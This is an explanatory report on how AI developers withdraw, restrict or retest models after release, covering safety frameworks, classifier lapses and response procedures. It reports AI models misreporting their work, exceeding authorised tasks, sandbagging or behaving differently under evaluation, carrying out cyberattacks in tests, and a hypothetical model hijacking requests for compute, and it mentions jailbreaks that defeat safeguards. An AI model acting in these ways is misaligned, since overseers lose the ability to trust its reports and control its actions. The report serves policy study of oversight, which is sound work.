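# Withdrawing or Restricting an AI Model After Release

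## What it means to withdraw or restrict a released model

AI models like those behind ChatGPT and Claude learn their behaviour from large amounts of data, whereas ordinary software follows rules written by a programmer. Training produces a very long list of numbers, called the model's weights, and anyone with a copy of them and enough computing power can run the model. A company releases a model when it lets outsiders use it, either by running it for them on computers that the company or a partner controls (a hosted model) or by letting anyone download the weights (an open-weight model).

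A restriction limits who may use a released model, how much, or for what, while the model stays in service. A withdrawal, or de-deployment, ends all outside access, temporarily or permanently. A recall tries to get back or disable copies that other people already have. Retirement ends access to an old model for commercial reasons, on a schedule the company announces in advance, and does not require a safety problem.

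### Commitments made before release

Most leading AI developers publish a safety framework, a policy on which AI capabilities call for which safeguards. A safeguard is a measure to stop people from using a model's dangerous abilities or stealing its weights. One common type is the classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests or answers and blocks those it classifies as dangerous.

Frameworks rest largely on if-then commitments. *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Karnofsky, Carnegie Endowment, 2024) explains that under such a commitment, if a model has capability X, risk mitigations Y must be in place, and the company will delay deployment if necessary. The threshold is the level of capability or risk at which the stronger safeguards become necessary. For example, a company might promise that if its tests show a model can guide someone with no training in biology through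 making a dangerous pathogen, it will not offer that model to the public until its classifiers reliably block such requests. The threshold here is the ability to guide a novice, and the classifiers are the safeguard. The commitment burdens the company because it may have to delay the release.

In September 2024 the Carnegie primer described catastrophic risks of this kind as a future concern because even the most powerful models were not yet capable enough to pose them, but that judgement was soon out of date. In November 2026 OpenAI rated two new models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, "critical" for cybersecurity and "high" for biology and chemistry, and it widened its monitoring and tightened its filters as a result, according to InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026), a Russian-language news report. OpenAI still put both models on sale. Crossing a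 threshold therefore need not keep a model off the market, but it changes the conditions under which the company may sell it, and much then depends on whether the safeguards hold.

### Why testing before release is not enough

An if-then commitment assumes that the company tests the model, adds any safeguards the results show are needed, and then releases it. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023), a paper for the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, described two ways this process can fail. Testing can miss a danger present at release, or the model can become more dangerous afterwards.

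Testing misses things partly because the methods are young and a general-purpose model has more uses than any team can try. Some dangers arise only outside the laboratory, where the model interacts with other software and people who intend harm, and some take time to appear because people must first work out how to misuse the model. O'Brien and colleagues also raised the possibility that a deceptive model might recognise a test and behave well until it was over. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) reports that methods for anticipating misuse are still immature, because what a model can do varies with how people prompt it and which tools they connect to it, and most organisations do not systematically list the ways someone could misuse their systems.

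The second kind of failure is less intuitive, since the weights may not change. Researchers and users find better ways of prompting a model, give it tools, or build software around it that lets it pursue a goal over many steps. O'Brien and colleagues give an invented example in which a company, after a long period of safe commercial use, raises the number of prompts per hour that customers may send. The old limit had stopped automated agents (programs that use the model to carry out long tasks) a few minutes into each hour. The higher limit makes these agents practical, startups sell them widely, and journalists then find that people are using them to run a destabilisation campaign against a small country. The company had tested its model, but the danger came from a change in the terms of service. A developer can create the same problem by releasing a series of small model updates without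 testing each one as it tested the original.

Safeguards can also fail even if the model is no more dangerous than tests showed. A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards, and the second update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) found that sophisticated attackers still succeeded about half the time when given ten attempts. That figure is a year old, and bypassing safeguards in a test is not the same as causing real harm. But under an if-then commitment, the company could release the model only because of its safeguards, so a reliable jailbreak removes the justification for the release. Sekulich (2026) reports in *Anthropic suspends new AI tools over US government security concerns* that a US government order led Anthropic to disable Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, days after its release, and that Anthropic understood the reason to be a suspected jailbreak.

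Being ready to withdraw or restrict a released model therefore adds one more layer of defence. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (Ee, O'Brien and colleagues, 2023) borrows the principle of layered defence from nuclear safety and cybersecurity, and illustrates it with a 1961 accident in which an American bomber broke up over North Carolina and released two nuclear bombs. One of the bombs began its detonation sequence. Three of its four safety mechanisms failed to stop it, and the fourth, a low-voltage switch, prevented the explosion.

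An extra layer of protection after release can also make people careless about the earlier ones. O'Brien and colleagues worry that competition may push companies to play down risks before release and rely on corrections afterwards. They found that some companies had delayed products for safety evaluations while others had rushed them out, and they still think prevention is better than correction.

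Withdrawing or restricting a model already in use interrupts other people's work. Holding a model back before release is a different act and disrupts customers less. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that OpenAI shelved the model in September 2026 because, in internal tests, it exceeded its authorised tasks and sometimes misreported what it had done. The model was due to debut in October, and no customer's product depended on it yet. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, about seven weeks later.

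### Forms of release

A company's options for withdrawing or restricting a released model depend mostly on where its weights are. The table shows the usual arrangements. An API is an interface that lets customers' software send requests to a hosted model.

| Form of release | Who holds the weights | What the developer still controls |
|---|---|---|
| Consumer app | The developer, on its own or rented servers | Accounts, usage limits, filters and the model version; it can end access for everyone |
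| API | The developer, on its own or rented servers | The same, though it may not know who uses the products that its customers have built |
| Cloud partner | The partner, on its servers | Whatever the contract and the technical set-up provide; the partner may have to carry out the step |
| Copy on a customer's own machines | The customer | Contract terms and future updates, plus any technical lock built in beforehand |
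| Open weights | Anyone who has downloaded them | Future versions, and licence terms that are hard to enforce |

When a model is offered through an app or an API, every request passes through a system the developer can change, so a prepared developer can restrict or withdraw access within minutes. O'Brien and colleagues point out that paying customers are fairly easy to identify, but the users of applications those customers build on the model are not, so the developer may need its customers to check identities and share data before it can block the right person.

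A developer's ability to restrict or withdraw a model that runs through cloud partners or on copies held by customers depends largely on agreements made before anything goes wrong. O'Brien and colleagues recommend that developers keep records of who can reach the model, by what route, who else holds the full weights and where each copy runs. They also want any partner with access to the weights to be obliged to carry out the developer's decisions to restrict or withdraw the model. Without such terms, a model could keep running elsewhere after its developer had decided to withdraw it.

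A model can also move down the table against its developer's wishes. If someone steals a hosted model's weights and publishes them, the model effectively becomes open-weight, and the developer's control over its own servers does not extend to the stolen copies. This is one reason frameworks treat weight theft as a safety issue as well as a commercial one.

### The range of responses

O'Brien and colleagues sort the available steps, which they call deployment corrections, into five categories. Four of them are restrictions, and the fifth is shutdown.

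A developer can restrict a released model by limiting who can use it. It can block particular people or groups, or it can cut off everyone except those on an allowlist of approved users. An allowlist is most useful when the developer cannot identify the attackers, because it lets users such as hospitals and emergency services keep their access.

Frequency limits cap the number of prompts, end users, applications built on the model, or calls the model makes to other software. They are useful against harms that depend on volume, such as mass-produced disinformation, but do much less where one good answer is enough to cause the damage.

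Limits on capabilities or features make the model less able or block some of its output. The developer can shorten the context window (how much text the model considers at once), stop customers from fine-tuning the model (training it further for their own purposes), reduce how far it can act without a person's approval, or filter its output for content such as malware and viral genome sequences. It can also try to train a dangerous ability out of the model. O'Brien and colleagues caution that the most familiar technique for this, reinforcement learning from human feedback, steers a model away from dangerous answers without removing the underlying ability. A patch (a change to a released model's safeguards that closes a known gap) usually belongs in this category.

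A developer can limit how a model is used by forbidding it in high-stakes settings such as self-driving cars, replacing it with a narrower model for a single application, or cutting off its access to web browsing and other tools. The effectiveness of a ban on a type of use depends on how well the developer knows its customers, so it requires identity checks.

Shutdown covers several steps that vary widely in severity. The company can pull the model from the market, disconnect the machines that run it, or commit not to bring it back until an independent review approves. It can also decommission the model, which includes destroying its data and systems. O'Brien and colleagues list decommissioning as one of four forms of shutdown. Deletion of the weights should be treated separately because the other steps leave a file that the company can load again, unless every copy is deleted.

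A developer can combine these steps. In one example from the paper, a company has firm evidence that someone has used its model to design a novel dangerous pathogen. The company calls an emergency meeting, keeps the model available to an allowlist of safety-critical users, and moves everyone else to the previous generation until it has fixed the problem. A rollback replaces a model with an earlier version of itself, and a fallback model is a less capable model that takes over the requests. Some steps can run automatically, which makes sense when a failure spreads too fast for people to meet first. Others need human judgement because nobody foresaw the problem.

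Having a range of options is useful largely because shutting a model down can break products and drive customers to competitors, and in some industries an interruption could lead to deaths. A company that can only shut a model down completely has a strong incentive to decide that a problem is not serious enough to act on.

A company can reverse nearly all of these steps. It can lift a usage limit, restore a feature or readmit a customer. In the hypothetical case of the automated agents, it lifts the hourly cap after several months, once it has identified those responsible and put other controls in place. It can also bring back a model that it has pulled or powered off if it kept the weights, although O'Brien and colleagues want an extremely high bar for redeploying a model that has proved capable of causing a catastrophe. A company that has retrained a model to remove an ability can return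 to the old weights if it saved them.

Withdrawing or restricting a model does not undo what happened before. If a user has already obtained a pathogen design and shared it, closing the account may prevent the next design but will not retrieve the first. Rolling back to an earlier model is not always safe either. In another of the paper's scenarios, a model secretly hijacks other users' requests to obtain more computing power. The company shuts it down without restoring an earlier model because it does not yet know whether the earlier ones would do the same.

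O'Brien and colleagues exclude open-weight models from all of this because they consider the restrictions "largely unenforceable" there. For example, a developer can't enforce a cap on prompts per hour when someone runs the model on their own computer. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) holds that nobody can contain such models after release, since others can retrain them to get around the built-in safeguards, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes the spread of risk as irreversible. The exclusion matters because open-weight models trailed the leading closed ones by less than a year in late 2025, by the *International AI Safety Report*'s estimate.

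Some restriction may still be possible when a model is open. Running a big model for many users takes a great deal of computing power, and most of those who do it rent that power from a few cloud companies. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that these companies could help to detect a harmful deployment, identify who is behind it and switch it off. This would reach the large operators, but not someone running a copy on their own hardware.

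## How a released model is found to have crossed a threshold

Before a company can restrict or withdraw a model, someone has to notice that it is more dangerous, or less well protected, than the company believed at release. The company may have missed an ability, the model may have been improved since release, or a safeguard may have failed. A model can also cross a threshold without changing if the company redefines the threshold.

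Much of the public detail concerns Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, point out that no other leading AI company explains in a structured way why it decided to go ahead with development and deployment. Anthropic probably has more known failures partly because it publishes more of them.

### Abilities that testing missed

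To test for a dangerous ability, evaluators have to get the model to display it, which researchers call elicitation. Poor elicitation makes a capable model look weak. In October 2024, Anthropic reviewed the first year of its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in the framework's public change log (Anthropic, 2026). Some of the company's tests had left out basic techniques such as chain-of-thought prompting (asking the model to reason step by step) and best-of-N (collecting many answers and keeping the best). Anyone trying to misuse the model could have used both. Anthropic judged it unlikely that it had seriously underestimated its models, and it did not report that it had missed a released model crossing a threshold.

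Better technique may not help if a model recognises the test. Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* reports that Anthropic found its models sometimes knew they were being evaluated and behaved differently. The company also thinks a model could "sandbag", or deliberately underperform on a test of dangerous abilities, either because a person told it to or for its own reasons. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists among its limitations that models might have stronger covert abilities than the company believes. Repeating a test would probably not expose a model that recognised it the first time, but more realistic tests or records of how the model behaves with real users might.

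### Abilities that grew after release

By late 2024, users had drawn new abilities out of released models, though Tech Policy Press (2024) judged the resulting incidents fairly harmless. Models have since gained many more tools. Anthropic recalls that language models were essentially chat programs when it wrote its first policy in 2023, but by 2026 they could browse the web, run code and operate a computer. Some of that change comes from newer models, so the comparison does not show how much tools add to an old one.

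How much these improvements affect a fixed model is poorly understood. In 2025 Anthropic counted them in months because it had no metric for their effect, and it said future gains were very difficult to estimate. Its testers were supposed to leave some safety margin for customers who fine-tune a model, or thieves who steal one, in the months after a test. Without a good measurement, nobody can be sure the margin is enough, which is the main argument for testing released models again.

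### Retesting

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) contained an explicit rule for when to do so. The company ran quick checks on new and existing models and carried out a full assessment if a model was "notably more capable" than the last one it had fully assessed. Either of two conditions was enough:

- The model showed at least a fourfold gain in Effective Compute on automated tests in risky domains. Effective Compute expresses better performance as the extra training computation that would have produced it. A fourfold gain means that the model does as well as the older one would have done with four times as much computation in training.
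- Six months' worth of fine-tuning and other elicitation improvements had accumulated.

The second condition matters most for released models, because it can apply to a model whose weights have not changed. The company's Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, could also order a full assessment at any time. Ideally, the testing and the decision that followed would take about a month.

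An earlier version of the policy required evaluations every three months. Anthropic missed one deadline by three days, then lengthened the interval to six months to avoid rushed elicitation. A quick, weak test can miss a dangerous ability, but a longer interval gives that ability more time to go unnoticed.

In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy as version 3.0, under which it reassesses models on a regular schedule. It commits to publishing a Risk Report every three to six months that covers all its publicly deployed models and any internal models that could pose significant further risks. A revision in May refined how it handles updates between reports when an individual model's risk changes. The reports are broader than the old assessments because they consider the company's models together and explain why it is going ahead. They also consider marginal risk, meaning the risk a model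 adds to what other companies' models already pose. Williams and Freund welcome the added openness but object that Anthropic still sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact.

Outside review has been limited. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed part of the August report for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. They called their review relatively lightweight. They worked only from the company's internal version of the report and checked its reasoning without independent access to the evidence behind it. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions.

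### Safeguards that failed

The best-documented case of safeguards that stopped working is one Anthropic disclosed in its August report. iXBT's *Anthropic 11 месяцев принимала чаты с отключёнными фильтрами биооружия* (2026), a Russian-language news report, says that from May 2025 to April 2026 the classifiers that block help with biological weapons were not running on the platforms where contractors rate the models' answers. About 50,000 vetted contractors held 133 million conversations there. An internal setting meant only for Anthropic's staff had turned off both the blocking and the logging. The company's monitoring systems never received the traffic, so staff could find the problem only by going back to the raw transcripts.

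Anthropic then used its model Claude Sonnet 5 to search all the conversations from the period. The model flagged 1,197 as suspicious, 757 of them from the company's own teams. Staff read 62 closely and found no clear malicious use. Anthropic concluded that other undiscovered problems had become more likely. In a separate lapse, contractors obtained a key to models including Mythos Preview, one of the most powerful at the time, which ran without the biology classifiers for about two weeks.

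These were gaps in coverage, not defects in the classifiers. To find defects, companies run bug bounties, which pay outsiders to attack their safeguards and report what works. Anthropic has also tried to automate the attacks. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* describes a system that the company compared with the bounties it ran on its biological weapons classifiers between April and September 2026. The goal was to match or exceed what the hundreds of bounty participants found collectively, and in October Anthropic declared the goal met, based on its own assessment. Neither method would have caught the classifier gap unless someone had thought to attack the contractor platforms, which Anthropic's February Risk Report had not treated as a source of risk.

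Governments can also alert a company to a weakness, as in June 2026, when a government reported a suspected jailbreak of Claude Fable 5 to the model's developer and ordered it to act.

### Incidents

Sometimes the first sign that a model has crossed a threshold is an incident. SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (2026) reports that Anthropic raised one of its risk ratings from "very low" to "low" after cyber incidents, including one in which three of its models carried out cyberattacks during internal tests. iXBT instead links the higher rating to missing classifiers. SC Media's explanation seems more plausible, because the rating concerns what models might do on their own, while the missing classifiers mainly made it easier for people to misuse them.

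The attacks happened in the company's tests, so they do not show that customers misused a released model. An incident in a test can still reveal a tendency that a released model shares. O'Brien and colleagues want developers to follow user complaints, news coverage and incident databases as well as their own logs. A company that relies only on its logs will miss misuse it never recorded, as the contractor platforms show.

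### Thresholds that moved

Anthropic's 2025 policy had two thresholds for AI that can do AI research. A model would cross the lower one if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at the company, and the higher one if it could dramatically speed up the development of more capable models. On 10 February 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the lower threshold, but admitted that this was getting harder to rule out confidently and that the assessments were more subjective than it would like. Two weeks later, version 3.0 of the policy replaced both thresholds with a single one, the ability to compress two years of 2018–2024 AI progress into one year. Anthropic had previously used the same wording to explain the higher threshold, so the change left a model close to the old lower threshold well short of the new one.

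In April Anthropic clarified that it meant a doubling in the overall progress of AI capabilities, not in researchers' productivity. In May it revised its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. According to *Anthropic 11 месяцев принимала чаты с отключёнными фильтрами биооружия*, the earlier wording covered models that significantly help attackers, while the new wording covers only models that can substitute for scarce human expertise. Anthropic's 2026 changes mostly made its thresholds harder to cross. A company that tightened a threshold instead might find that a model already on sale was over it.

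Even so, the company declared a crossing in November. METR had just finished a study of its pace of development, using scores for unreleased models, other internal data and interviews with staff. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports the main finding, that Anthropic was developing its systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier. Anthropic redacted much of the study, so others can't easily check it, and the study used the previous year as its baseline, while the policy uses 2018–2024. Five days later, in a document for prospective shareholders, the company announced that it had met the threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, quotes the company as saying it based the decision on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current ones. The documentation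 for its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, was dated the previous day and stated that this model had not met the threshold, though the assessment was uncertain. Zinner thinks both can be true, because the documentation covers a single model, while the announcement is about where the company's research is heading.

### Who decides, and what happens in doubt

Under the 2025 policy, the evidence went into a Capability Report. It had to identify the most likely ways someone could cause harm with the model, present test results, show that testers had tried hard enough to draw out dangerous abilities, and forecast whether scores would rise before the next round of testing. Testers had to use versions without the usual safety training, since a refusal could hide an ability that a jailbreak would uncover. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then decided whether to go ahead.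 If they chose to, they first had to share the report with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body with a role in the company's governance.

Anthropic did not have to show that a model was dangerous before strengthening its safeguards. If it could not show that the model was sufficiently far below the threshold, it would act as though the model had crossed it, and then check whether the model might also have crossed the next one. The company expected that it might treat models this way for a substantial period even when they were not demonstrably close to the threshold. The rule causes customers some inconvenience when a model turns out to be harmless, but it lets the company act without waiting for proof of danger, which could come only after someone has made a biological weapon.

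A strict rule can also make a company reluctant to admit that a model has crossed a threshold. Williams and Freund report that this was one of Anthropic's reasons for the 2026 rewrite, because declaring that a model had crossed a high threshold could have led to very costly measures or even a pause. Under version 3.0, the board and the Trust must approve a Risk Report if the decision to proceed rests partly on marginal risk. Since April 2026 the Trust has also been able to request an outside review of a report.

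### The four stages of a response

A company gains little from being the first to notice a problem if it has not decided who may act on it. O'Brien and colleagues divide the work into four stages, which they adapted from cybersecurity.

*Preparation* begins with threat modelling, in which staff trace a possible catastrophe back to specific weaknesses and choose what should trigger a response. The company writes down who belongs to the response team and which decisions each person may take, including when senior managers are unreachable. The paper suggests basing the team on the security operations centres that large companies staff around the clock. It also describes the Andon cord in Toyota's factories, which any worker on the line can pull to stop production. Giving more staff the authority to stop a model in this way should make stops faster, though presumably it would also lead to more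 mistaken ones.

*Monitoring* combines regular tests of the released model, automated checks on its inputs and outputs, and reports from outsiders. Staff must then separate real incidents from false alarms and from harmless activity such as authorised testing. In the contractor case, 63% of the conversations that Anthropic's search flagged came from its own teams. If too many alerts are empty, staff may start to ignore them.

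*Execution* consists of containment, which limits the damage, for example by closing an account, and remediation, which removes the cause, perhaps by retraining the model. Remediation takes longer because the company must check that the repair works and has not created new faults.

*Follow-up* includes deciding whether to restore service, ideally after testing by outsiders, and reviewing why the company's threat models failed to anticipate the problem. The company then uses the findings in its preparation.

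In the paper's scenario of a model that hijacks other users' requests, about 15% of requests receive unrelated answers between 1 and 2 a.m. Only a tenth of those answers go straight to a person who can mark them as unsatisfactory. That is 1.5% of all requests, below the company's automatic limit of 3%. Over the next hour the share of unrelated answers rises to 30%. If everyone who sees one complains and nobody else does, complaints reach the limit at about 3 a.m., and the system cuts off all but a small group of essential users. By 5 a.m. the night team has concluded that someone has hacked the service. The chief executive is asleep, so the team leader follows the written plan and shuts the model down without further approval. The team discovers only afterwards that the model itself was responsible. Most users are exposed for about two hours, and the automatic limit cuts them off before anyone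 understands the problem.

### Exposure time

The time for which outsiders can use a dangerous model or exploit a broken safeguard is a simple sum:

exposure time = time to detect + time to decide + time to put the fix in place

The detection period starts when the danger becomes available and ends when the company learns of it. In the illustration below, the eleven months in the first row come from the contractor case. The thirty days in the second row come from Anthropic's 2025 target for testing and deciding. The other figures are assumptions.

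| Case | Detect | Decide | Fix | Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow: a classifier is off and nobody notices | 330 days | 7 days | 1 day | 338 days |
| Fast: a researcher reports a dangerous new prompting method the next day, and the company tests fully before acting | 1 day | 30 days | 1 day | 32 days |
| The same report, but the company restricts the model first and tests afterwards | 1 day | 1 day | 1 day | 3 days |

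In the slow case, detection accounts for 98% of the exposure, so deciding and repairing instantly would save only eight days. The company would gain far more from routinely checking that every route to the model still passes through the classifiers. In the fast case, the decision takes 94% of the time. The company can reduce the exposure by acting as though the model has crossed the threshold and restricting it while the tests are still running. The third row depends on having a fix ready that takes a day. If the only remedy were to retrain the model, the fix could easily become the longest part.

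Retesting on a schedule also has a predictable delay. If a dangerous ability emerges at a random point in a six-month cycle, the next assessment is three months away on average and six at most. Another month for testing and deciding brings the total to about four months on average and seven at most. Three-month cycles would cut the average wait for the assessment to about six weeks, provided the tests were still good enough to find the ability. User reports, bug bounties and live monitoring can shorten the delay further because they can reveal the ability between assessments.

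## What companies' safety frameworks promise to do after release

A safety framework can shorten the time a company takes to decide by settling in advance who may restrict or withdraw a released model, on what evidence and how soon. Hardly any framework does this. In 2025, twelve AI companies had published frameworks, and at least three mentioned taking a released model out of service: Anthropic, xAI (which develops the Grok models) and the chip maker NVIDIA. At least two, Anthropic and NVIDIA, also mentioned deleting weights. Anthropic wrote that it "will" take these steps, xAI that it "may" shut a system down, and NVIDIA that removal "can be considered". Anthropic dropped its clause in February 2026, so of these three companies only xAI and NVIDIA still mention withdrawal, and both treat it as optional.

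### How the twelve frameworks score

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), written for SaferAI, compares the frameworks of twelve companies that had agreed at the 2024 AI Seoul Summit to publish them. Six other companies that made the same commitment, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI, had not published one. Alibaba and DeepSeek had neither made the commitment nor published a framework, so there was nothing to score.

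The researchers scored each framework from 0% to 100% on 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A score of 0% meant the framework ignored the criterion, and 50% meant it addressed the criterion moderately well but left important gaps. Firm commitments such as "we will" scored higher than tentative ones such as "we may consider". Anthropic came first with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33% and G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates, with 24%. Cohere came last with 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that copied the best existing wording on every criterion would have scored 54%, so the low scores seem to reflect companies' choices as well as the difficulty of meeting the criteria.

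These scores measure only published text, so a careful company that publishes little does badly, and a company that breaks its promises loses nothing. For example, xAI promised to share test results and then released Grok 4 without a model card, the document in which developers usually report them. SaferAI helped to write G42's framework, which came third. AI Lab Watch scored Google DeepMind at 20% and Meta at 5%, whereas here they received 20% and 21%. Stelling and colleagues attribute the difference to their narrow focus on what the frameworks explicitly promise, which suits the question of what companies have said they will do after release.

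One criterion comes close to that question, namely whether a company has a policy of pausing development until it can meet the safeguards its framework requires. Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and xAI each scored 50%, and the other eight companies scored 25% or less.

The four equal scores stand for quite different promises:

- OpenAI promised to "halt further development" at its critical thresholds, but its framework did not address withdrawing a model already on sale.
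- Anthropic promised to pause the training of more capable models and mentioned withdrawal as a last resort.
- Meta promised to stop development if its safeguards failed, but only for a model that would "uniquely enable" one of its threat scenarios.
- xAI wrote that it "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system" if the risk was "material and unjustifiable".

The criterion is mainly about development, so a company can reach the top score without promising anything about released models. NVIDIA got 25% or less, although its framework names both market removal and deletion. The criterion also does not measure whether a company could carry out a withdrawal or how quickly. Frameworks in general also focus more on development. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists conditions for halting development as a shared feature, and describes them as applying when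 a dangerous ability emerges before the safeguards are ready.

Other criteria deal more directly with the period after release, and scores on them were low. Nine of the twelve frameworks scored 10% or less on monitoring released models for new kinds of risk. Six scored 10% or less on checking whether safeguards still work, and seven on committing to a regular schedule of tests. Scores for emergency procedures varied more. NVIDIA scored 75%, largely for promising regular safety drills, and Anthropic, G42 and xAI scored 50%, while Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Naver and Cohere scored 10% or less.

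### The wording, company by company

The table gives the frameworks' wording that applies to released models. The rows for Anthropic and NVIDIA come from the companies' own documents, and the rest come from Stelling and colleagues, who scored versions in force before February 2026. A dash means their main results include no wording on the point, though the framework may contain some.

| Framework | Restriction | Withdrawal | Deletion of weights | Trigger | Who decides |
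|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 2.2 (May 2025) | Interim measures, such as blocking answers | "Will", if interim measures are inadequate | "Will", if the company cannot secure the weights | The model needs safeguards that the company cannot put in place immediately | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer |
| Anthropic, version 3.4 (July 2026) | Will keep current safeguards at least as strong | "Would strongly consider pausing" deployment | None | None for a released model | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer |
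| OpenAI, version 2 | Limiting access to vetted users, as one type of safeguard | None | — | A critical threshold, for halting development | Company leadership; the board can reverse its decision |
| Google DeepMind, version 3.0 | — | — | — | Monitoring after release, which "may" lead to a new safety case | An "appropriate governance function" |
| Meta, first framework | — | — | — | A model that would "uniquely enable" a threat scenario, for halting development | A leadership team |
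| xAI (August 2025) | Optional incident steps | "May", temporarily | — | "Material and unjustifiable" risk | — |
| Microsoft | — | — | — | Retesting at least every six months | Senior executives with delegated authority |
| Amazon | — | — | — | A test result above its critical threshold, which staff must report | Senior leadership receives the report |
| NVIDIA (August 2025) | Can reduce access or return to an earlier version | "Can be considered" as a last resort | "Can be considered" as a last resort | Misuse or severe risk | Nobody named for this step |

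The table has no column for deadlines because the only deadline for any of these steps in the wording it draws on is "promptly", in Anthropic's version 2.2. The four remaining frameworks, from G42, Naver, Magic and Cohere, all scored 25% or less on pausing development. G42 has a governance board for frontier AI, and Naver's board of directors or its risk committee makes the final decisions.

Companies also revise their frameworks. A later edition of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* still lists Meta's original framework among the twelve. Meta has since published its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework v2*, which adds a group of possible catastrophes that the company wants to research before treating them as formal thresholds.

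NVIDIA's framework, *Frontier AI Risk Assessment* (Simkin, Pope and colleagues, 2025), is the one that names "full market removal", which it lists as a last resort alongside deleting "the model and its components". It cites O'Brien and colleagues' paper on deployment corrections for the idea, so that paper's shutdown category has reached at least one company's published policy. Short of removal, NVIDIA can go back to a previous version or stop offering a model if serious misuse emerges once it is in use.

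NVIDIA's approach is unusual because it treats quick withdrawal as a way to lower a numerical risk score:

risk = frequency × (duration + speed of onset) × (detectability + predictability)

In NVIDIA's score, frequency runs from 1 to 4 and the other four parts run from 0.5 to 2. Higher numbers are worse, so the highest possible score is 4 × (2 + 2) × (2 + 2) = 64. A permanent harm scores 2 for duration and a passing one scores 0.5. If NVIDIA withdrew a model fast enough to turn the worst possible permanent harm into a passing one, the score would fall by more than a third, to 4 × (0.5 + 2) × (2 + 2) = 40. The other parts of the score would not change, because withdrawal does not make the harm rarer, slower to arrive or easier to see coming.

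The clause may have little effect in practice. Simkin and colleagues state that NVIDIA was not developing frontier models at the time, which makes a last resort for them easy to promise. NVIDIA also publishes the weights of many of its models, and taking one of those off the market does not remove existing copies.

### Anthropic's withdrawal clause

Until February 2026, Anthropic's framework had the most explicit clause on released models of any in the table. The clause grew out of the company's first policy, from September 2023, in which, according to Williams and Freund, Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next capability level. Section 6.2 of version 2.2 turned this commitment into a sequence of steps.

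Section 6.2 applied when Anthropic determined that a model needed ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3) safeguards but the company could not implement them immediately. These stronger safeguards consist of a deployment standard, which protects against people misusing the model, and a security standard, which protects against criminals, terrorists and most other attackers stealing the weights. The section treated failure to meet the two standards differently.

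Anthropic would start with interim measures, which had to give the same level of assurance as the standard it had not yet met but be faster or simpler to put in place. Against misuse, it might block some answers, send questions on one subject to a less capable model, or make its automated monitoring more sensitive. Against theft, it might move the weights to a single-purpose, isolated network. Among the measures that met the safety criteria, it would choose whichever changed least for customers. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer could approve the measures, and had to share their plan with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust.

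If interim measures could not "adequately mitigate risk", Anthropic promised to withdraw the model for a misuse problem or delete its weights for a security problem. It would replace a withdrawn model with one below the threshold, and could bring the original back once it met the deployment standard. Anthropic wrote that such restrictions "should rarely be necessary". It also promised not to train any model of comparable or greater ability until the company had met the security standard.

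Read in full, the clause provided for deletion only when the company could not guard the weights. Withdrawing a model does not prevent theft, because a thief can copy a stored file whether or not customers are using the model. A company with well-guarded weights can stop customers from misusing a model without destroying it. But if a model had proved far too dangerous for its classifiers, Anthropic would only have stopped selling it and would have kept it indefinitely.

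In the clause, "promptly" could mean a day or a month. Another part of the policy came closer to a standard for speed by requiring Anthropic to show that it would find and fix jailbreaks quickly enough to prevent the system from meaningfully increasing an attacker's ability to cause a catastrophe. Tying the speed of a fix to the harm it prevents is sensible, but it gave outsiders no deadline to check. The test for moving from interim measures to withdrawal was also loose. Interim measures had to be as good as the full standard, yet withdrawal followed only if they could not "adequately" reduce the risk, and the clause did not cover measures that were adequate but not as good as the full standard. The two people who approved the interim measures in effect also judged whether withdrawal was necessary.

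The trigger also covered only the ASL-3 safeguards, because Anthropic had not yet specified the next level, and it depended on the company recognising that a safeguard was missing. Version 2.2 was in force for most of the eleven months in which the biology classifiers were off on the contractor platforms, but the trigger could not help because nobody at the company knew they were off.

In Version 2.2, Anthropic also promised to write internal procedures for severe jailbreaks in released models, including restricting access in emergencies it could not handle any other way, and to run exercises to test its readiness. Some earlier plans were more detailed but not binding. In October 2024, Anthropic described a rapid response to jailbreaks in which it would retrain its classifiers on the new attack. If a patch was not ready at once, it would reinforce the safety limits in the meantime by adjusting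 the instructions it gives the model.

### What replaced the clause

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) has no equivalent of section 6.2. It drops the steps from interim measures to withdrawal, the rule on deleting weights and the promise to run emergency exercises. Anthropic mainly argued that the world could end up less safe if one developer paused while its competitors continued with weak safeguards. It also wrote that fixed lists of controls for future models had proved "overly rigid".

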